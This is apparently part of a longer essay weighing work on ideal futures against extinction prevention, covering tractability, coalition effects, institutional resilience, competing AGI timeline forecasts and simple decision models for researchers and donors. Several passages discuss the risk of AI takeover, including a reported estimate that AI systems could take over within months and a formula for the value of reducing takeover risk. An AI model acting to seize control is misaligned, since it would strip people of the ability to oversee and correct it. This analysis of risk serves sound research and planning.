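The risk researcher David Manheim thinks the main problem is that nobody knows how to improve the distant future. In *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (Davidmanheim, 2025), posted during the EA Forum's debate week in March 2025, he argued that researchers know the most likely sources of extinction and have some ways to reduce them, if only by not causing them. He thinks hardly anyone has explored the open-ended set of better futures. He sees no single way to control how good the future will be, and very little evidence from history about what guides a civilisation over thousands of years. Worst of all, he suspects that most attempts would help in some plausible futures and do harm in others, and that nobody knows which of those futures is more likely.

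This last point matters even to someone who can tell help from harm slightly better than chance. Suppose a project has a 55% chance of improving the future and a 45% chance of making it worse by the same amount. Its expected benefit is a tenth of what it would be if success were certain. A project to prevent extinction could therefore be the better choice even if its possible effect were much smaller.

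One commenter responded by listing successes such as the abolition of slavery, votes for women, nuclear treaties and free treatment for HIV. Most of these campaigns won concrete changes in the laws and customs of their own time, and the benefits lasted. The commenter therefore favored supporting present reforms, and had trouble seeing how anything more indirect would work. Manheim mostly agreed. The list shows that people can improve the future deliberately, but the campaigners were fighting particular evils, as Popper recommended, and didn't need a theory of where society should end up.

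Tyler John, another participant, gave a more direct argument that the long-term future is tractable. People could build extremely powerful AI agents with goals that are well understood and change only in predictable ways. If nothing could compete with these agents, they would determine what happened throughout the reachable universe. The people who chose their goals would thus have predictably shaped the far future. Derek Shiller argued more generally that technology will make people better at designing institutions that sustain themselves.

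Manheim replied that giving AI agents well-understood goals is the central problem of AI alignment, which most people would place closer to preventing extinction. He added that, without much more progress, building powerful agents with simple goals would almost guarantee disaster. This weakens John's argument as a case for separate work on good futures, but if alignment succeeds, developers will still have to decide what to align the agents with. John's argument also shows only that somebody could shape the future. A researcher who writes about good goals will have little effect unless the people who control the agents read her work and agree with it.

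MacAskill regards this objection as the strongest argument against his view. He notes that many researchers who tried to reduce the risk of astronomical amounts of suffering have concluded that they are "clueless" about what would help. Even so, he argues that people should at least try to find out how tractable the work is. That is a reasonable case for a small research effort, because a few people working for a few years could discover whether useful projects exist, but it can't justify a large effort until they have found some.

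Of the actions Forethought recommends, preventing extreme concentrations of power requires the least work on end states, and it is the one we can be most confident would help. Choosing values for AI systems and making rules for space depend more on a view of what is good, and it is much harder to tell whether a proposal would do harm. The difficulty of making progress is therefore a strong objection to modest targets as well as to blueprints.

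### Keeping allies together

Public debate about ideal futures could also drive allies apart. Popper argued that people agree much more easily about evils than about ideals. Those who suffer can say so, and others can hardly deny that they would not want to change places with them. Few people, if any, can judge a plan for a whole society. He thought that supporters of rival ideals end up using force when they have no rational way to settle their dispute.

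A socialist, a libertarian and a conservative Christian can all support a law against AI systems that help people make biological weapons. They might find it harder to work together if the organisation behind the law also published its views on who should own the galaxies. *AI 2040* left such material out of its main text because of a milder version of this worry.

For AI safety, though, this is still mostly a prediction, and there is some evidence that a movement that avoids ideals can lose allies too. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks from AI seriously, but Loi and colleagues consider genuine dialogue with longtermists impossible as long as longtermists treat extinction as categorically more important than present harms. They object that focusing on dangers everybody fears lets people avoid difficult trade-offs and legitimate democratic questions, including what kind of society AI should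 serve.

If allies avoid discussing who should control aligned AI, they may also only postpone their disagreement until somebody is about to take control, when far more is at stake and there is less time to compromise. An earlier discussion could at least show which conditions they agree on.

The coalition argument concerns what organisations say in public, so it gives researchers little reason to stop studying good futures. It is a strong reason not to campaign for a detailed utopia, especially given how badly Karnofsky's examples did in his survey. Modest conditions should divide people less, though the condition that many moral views can flourish would put off anyone who believes other views should disappear.

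### Institutions and resilience

Other critics would spend the effort on present institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set by people and organisations, which they think will adapt more slowly than the technology advances. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected both utopian and dystopian visions of it.

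Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Many people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Sceptics answer that clinical trials take years, however fast AI discovers new drugs. They agree with the sceptics but also want to ask how regulators could make drug testing faster and more efficient. They would treat other institutions the same way, as sources of stability that need serious reform. They also want a broad set of defences against AI risks, and think the most neglected is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

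Some of this work has begun. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a country is to AI-related risks, how well it can cope with them and how well it can adapt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* starts from the view that the greatest risks of new technologies usually come from how people use them, and calls for better evidence on how different sectors are using AI.

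AlgorithmWatch's priorities are more political. Loi and colleagues want to protect rights, hold companies accountable and give affected people a say, for example through assessments of how an AI system affects fundamental rights. They think longtermists underrate dangers that develop in several steps. For example, human rights violations may weaken a democracy, which may then fail to cooperate with other countries, leaving the world unable to deal with an existential threat. They find this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, but accept that research is needed to show how far longtermists do underrate such dangers.

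A big practical advantage of this position is that people can start now and find out within a few years whether a reform worked. It also requires less agreement about the future. But resilience alone doesn't make a society good, since a well-organised dictatorship might cope very well with cyberattacks and epidemics. In MacAskill's account, shocks such as droughts and diseases have often brought down an existing order, so a society that can withstand all of them may also be impossible to change. Reformers who want resilience without this danger have to decide which features of a society should survive a shock and which should stay open to challenge.

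They also need some idea of what institutions are for. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to "keep serving their purpose". A drug regulator's purpose is clear enough, but it is much harder to say what purpose is served by a labour market in which AI does most of the work, or a parliament whose members take all their advice from AI. Defining those purposes requires modest end-state work.

The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Loi and colleagues close by hoping for "institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives", which could also describe MacAskill's viatopia. They mainly disagree about how quickly AI will change society. If organisations delay AI's effects for decades, people can correct most mistakes as they go, and separate work on end states adds little. If the largest changes happen within a few years, as MacAskill expects, ordinary reform may be too slow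 for the decisions that matter most.

### A treaty that expires

Some of the objections apply to modest targets much more than others do. For example, a researcher might propose that every treaty on AI or space lapse after thirty years unless its members renew it. Forethought recommends temporary commitments of this general kind.

People who urge humility have no reason to object, because the expiry date is there in case the proposal is wrong. People who would leave decisions to wiser successors should like the proposal too, since it returns the question to those successors. It would probably cause little of the division among allies that others fear, and those who prefer to strengthen institutions could regard it as their own kind of work. All four groups would object to a detailed plan for the society of 2100.

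Survival and tractability are harder tests. A treaty that limited dangerous AI could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent if it expired during a crisis. A country that expected to be stronger in thirty years might refuse to renew, and its rivals might attack or seize territory before the deadline. The researcher can't assume that her proposal would do more good than harm. But she can study how governments behaved as earlier treaties neared expiry, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about a finished utopia.

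## Do short timelines make end-state work less worthwhile?

A study of how governments behave as treaties near expiry could take three years, and building a new field of research takes longer. A researcher who expects the transition next year has little reason to start either and will prefer projects that produce results sooner. Forecasts could therefore reduce end-state work even if producing them took no resources away from it.

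Some people in AI safety have deliberately adjusted their plans in this way. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Nikola, 2024) drew on several small workshops, with around 50 participants in all, about how to act if AGI is close. Nikola expected AGI in 2027 at the time, but by February 2026 had moved the date to the end of 2029. Someone who gave up a three-year project in December 2024 because they expected AGI to arrive first might have regretted it fourteen months later.

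Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) calls short timelines one of the strongest arguments against work on good futures. AI safety and AI governance took many years to become established fields, and superintelligence may arrive before research on good futures is established. Forethought concludes that such work "looks comparatively better in worlds where AGI comes 3+ years in the future".

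Forethought's supplement doesn't explain why the threshold is three years rather than two or five. Work that looks comparatively worse if AGI comes sooner may still have value. The threshold date also depends on when someone starts. It was August 2028 when the supplement was published in August 2025, but for somebody starting now it is the end of 2029.

Some questions, such as who should govern distant space, will come up only late in an intelligence explosion. By then AI systems will be doing much of the research, so early human work may not matter. Forethought thinks this often justifies heavily discounting the value of early work, but that work discounted by 90% can still be worth doing if enough is at stake. Some opportunities close early, and early work can affect when and how people use superintelligent AI on these questions.

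### How far apart are the forecasts?

In an interview recorded in late July 2026 and summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. By November, his group had moved its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027 because of METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress. Lifland and colleagues reported that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by then.

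The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of around 2050 for AGI, more than twenty years later than Kokotajlo's date, but the two can't be compared directly. Kokotajlo's milestone covers only AI research, while the panel's covers every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could replace a company's AI researchers and still be a poor lawyer. The institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when it is first built.

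The assumptions differ too. The AI Futures Project said in August that its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out the chance that governments intervene. The panel could allow for intervention, but its date of 2050 assumes agreement comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Adjusting for that 80% makes the chance of agreement about 40% by 2050 and about 20% by 2039. These figures are approximate because the panel's median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

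Someone could even believe both forecasts. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines often accept that AI will soon automate AI research, but doubt that this will quickly lead to AI that outdoes experts in every field, because data in other fields may be slow to collect. METR's report covers only AI research, so it gives these people no reason to change their minds. But Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in November that the recent evidence for shorter timelines also makes an intelligence explosion more likely. If he is right, little time may pass between the two milestones.

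Other forecasts vary just as widely. Sentinel, a forecasting team, gave a range of 2028 to 2050, with a median of 2039, for AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no slowdown or catastrophe. *Broad Timelines*, an essay about planning under this uncertainty, cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

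Recent experience favours the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Only AI company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and then only slightly. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd also found that most forecasters had rightly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. This only weakly supports the panel's 2050 date, because the panel was asked what AI could do in each occupation, not how many employers would use it.

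Forecasts also change quickly. Wiblin (2026) described how short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and how by the end of the year forecasts were longer than they had been before those models. They then shortened again, and in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A researcher who changed plans with every shift would have dropped a long project, resumed it and dropped it again within two years.

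### Does the work do more good if the transition is late?

People often prepare for the shortest plausible timelines because few others are doing so and because the risk of AI takeover is higher. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and MacAskill, questions this. By "leverage" they mean how much good an effort would do if the transition came at a particular time, leaving aside how likely that is. They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They also separate two kinds of impact:

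takeover impact = reduction in the chance of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = increase in the value of the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

End-state work mostly has trajectory impact, so it achieves little if AI takes over. Taylor and MacAskill think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if the transition comes late, partly because the AI safety field would have more years to grow. They put the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large after eight more years. AI would also probably improve more slowly once it could do AI research, so developers would have longer to use weaker AI systems they trust to supervise stronger ones.

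They admit that today's methods might be unusually safe, because current systems learn about human values from human text and whatever replaces them by 2045 might not do so.

Taylor and MacAskill are unsure whether people could do more to improve the future if the transition came late. Researchers would understand the problems better and have more money, but the AI safety community would probably lose influence over AI projects, especially if governments or Chinese companies ran them. They tentatively recommend that people trying to improve the future's value focus on transitions at least ten years away.

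A better chance of avoiding takeover isn't enough to justify that advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 60% chance of avoiding a takeover if the transition comes early and an 80% chance if it comes late. The same improvement to the future is then worth a third more in the late case. But a researcher who thinks an early transition is twice as likely should still prepare for that one, since 2/3 × 60% is 40% and 1/3 × 80% is only 27%. She should prepare for the late case only if her work would improve the future more than one and a half times as much there. A ten-year research programme easily meets that condition because it would achieve almost nothing if the transition came next year, but an effort to prevent a coup might not meet it.

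The note's numerical estimates are for the other half of the comparison, which is how good the future would be by default without a takeover. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four probabilities for every date and multiplied them together. Taylor's figure comes first in each cell.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gains extreme power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
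| No other catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and reach good compromises | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 according to Taylor, and 54% more according to MacAskill. Both still think experienced researchers who can start now should focus on short timelines, because those researchers could probably reduce the risk enough to make up the difference.

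Nearly all of 2035's advantage over 2027 comes from the rows on values and reflection. The first two rows together make 2035 only 4% better on Taylor's figures and 6% better on MacAskill's. Yet Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main reason short timelines are worse. This is partly because the first row counts only cases where fewer than 20 people control nearly everything, so rule by a hundred people would lower the third row instead. Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which reduces 2035's advantage over 2045 from 93% to 75% on her estimates.

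Taylor calls most of her numbers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels particularly unsure about the row on reflection. Both say they could easily have found the future most valuable on short timelines if they had made the estimates on a different day. Better forecasts of AI progress wouldn't remove much of this uncertainty. Filling in the third row requires deciding which values are good enough, which is a question for end-state work.

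A commenter on *Broad Timelines* thought most people should focus on short timelines even though the date of the transition is very uncertain, because work aimed at an early transition usually remains useful if it comes late, while work aimed at a late transition tends to be less useful if it comes early. The commenter was most sympathetic to the counterargument that a lot of effort should go into better futures and that this work has more leverage on longer timelines, but doubted both claims while being very uncertain.

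A researcher with a ten-year plan for end-state work could publish short papers along the way, so that some of her work would be useful even if the transition came early. For example, a paper on which rules for AI systems later generations should be able to change would be useful in 2027 and still useful in 2035.

### Saving money until AI can do the research

Donors can also respond to short timelines by waiting. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Davidson discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion. They think a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because markets don't seem to have priced it in. The donor could then pay for AIs to do research, so the difficulty of hiring people would no longer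 make organisations hard to expand.

Some of the research they would fund is close to end-state work. They mention neglected "armchair fields" such as population ethics, which includes the question of how to compare futures with different numbers of people, and social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

They also discuss several reasons for doubt. New money could crowd out her donations, and a richer world might offer worse opportunities. Turning $1 million into $10 million gains her nothing if each dollar then achieves only a tenth as much. Her values could also change while she waits, though she could guard against that by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

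MacAskill himself worries that learning to give away large sums well may take years of real projects, one after another, and that no amount of AI labour can shorten this process. AI developers have a similar problem. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Arvind Narayanan largely agreed that developers have to test products such as self-driving cars in the real world, wait for the results and find people willing to take part.

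Social change would face the same limit. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if AI systems think a hundred times as fast as people, social progress would depend partly on humans "who are only thinking at 1x speed". He expected the pace to be somewhere between those two speeds, because people would have AI assistants.

This suggests that donors should leave much of the theory for later and start now on work that AI can't speed up. For example, a foundation might want to know whether citizens' assemblies still work well after their members have relied on AI advisers for three years. AI could analyse the results in minutes, but the assemblies would still have to run for three years. If the transition comes next year, though, the experiment will end before it has taught anyone much. Slow experiments are the hardest work to postpone, but they are also the most likely to be wasted if timelines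 are short.

### When would a better forecast help?

Suppose a researcher must choose between two projects. A quick one is worth 6 units whenever the transition comes. A slow end-state project, such as the study of assemblies, is worth 10 units if the transition is more than three years away and 0 otherwise. If p is her probability that the transition is more than three years away, the slow project has an expected value of 10p, so she should choose it if p is above 60%.

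At 70%, the slow project is worth 7 and she chooses it. If she could first learn for certain when the transition will come, she would choose the slow project 70% of the time and the quick one 30%. Her expected value would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, so perfect foresight is worth 1.8 units to her. But a new forecast that only lowers her estimate from 70% to 65% wouldn't change her choice.

Most useful forecasts lie between these cases. Suppose she expects a forecast to move her estimate to either 90% or 50%, with equal odds. At 90% she would choose the slow project, worth 9, and at 50% the quick one, worth 6. The average is 7.5, so reading the forecast gains her half a unit. If it could move her only to 75% or 65%, she would choose the slow project either way, so the forecast would be worth nothing for this decision, however accurate it was.

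| Chance that the transition is over three years away | Best expected value without foresight | With perfect foresight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 6 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 7 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.3 |

Foresight is most useful to someone who can't decide between the projects, and of very little use to someone who is already nearly sure she has plenty of time.

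Current forecasts put p on both sides of 60%. Lifland and his co-authors gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If that counts as the transition, even the most cautious of them could put p at 65% only by ruling out its arrival in 2028 or 2029, so they would almost certainly choose the quick project. The panel's answers imply a p of at least 80%, so its members would choose the slow one. Evidence about which group is right would therefore be valuable, but an update that moved Kokotajlo's date from March to September 2027 would not change the choice.

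One good forecast can serve everyone who faces the same decision. If fifty researchers were each at 70%, perfect foresight would be worth 90 units to them in total. That could justify a lot of forecasting, but a second forecast based on the same evidence would add very little.

The possibility of an agreed slowdown, as in *AI 2040*, raises p, but perhaps not by enough. Suppose a researcher sees a 15% chance of a pause lasting over three years, and only a 10% chance that the transition will take that long without such a pause. Her p is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10, or 23.5%, and she should still choose the quick project.

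Changing the project could help more than improving the forecast. If publishing as she goes makes the researcher's slow project worth 3 even when the transition comes early, the break-even probability falls from 60% to 43%. The quick project could also be end-state work, such as advice on which values a company should give its next AI system. Short timelines would then change which end-state questions people study without reducing how many people study them.

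Different projects may also have different deadlines, which the example leaves out. Developers may settle the values of powerful AI systems years before anyone can claim another star system, so there may be time to finish a study of space law but not one of AI values. Forecasts of when AI will automate coding or research help only indirectly with choosing between such projects. A researcher would learn more from a forecast of when the decision she hopes to influence will become hard to reverse.
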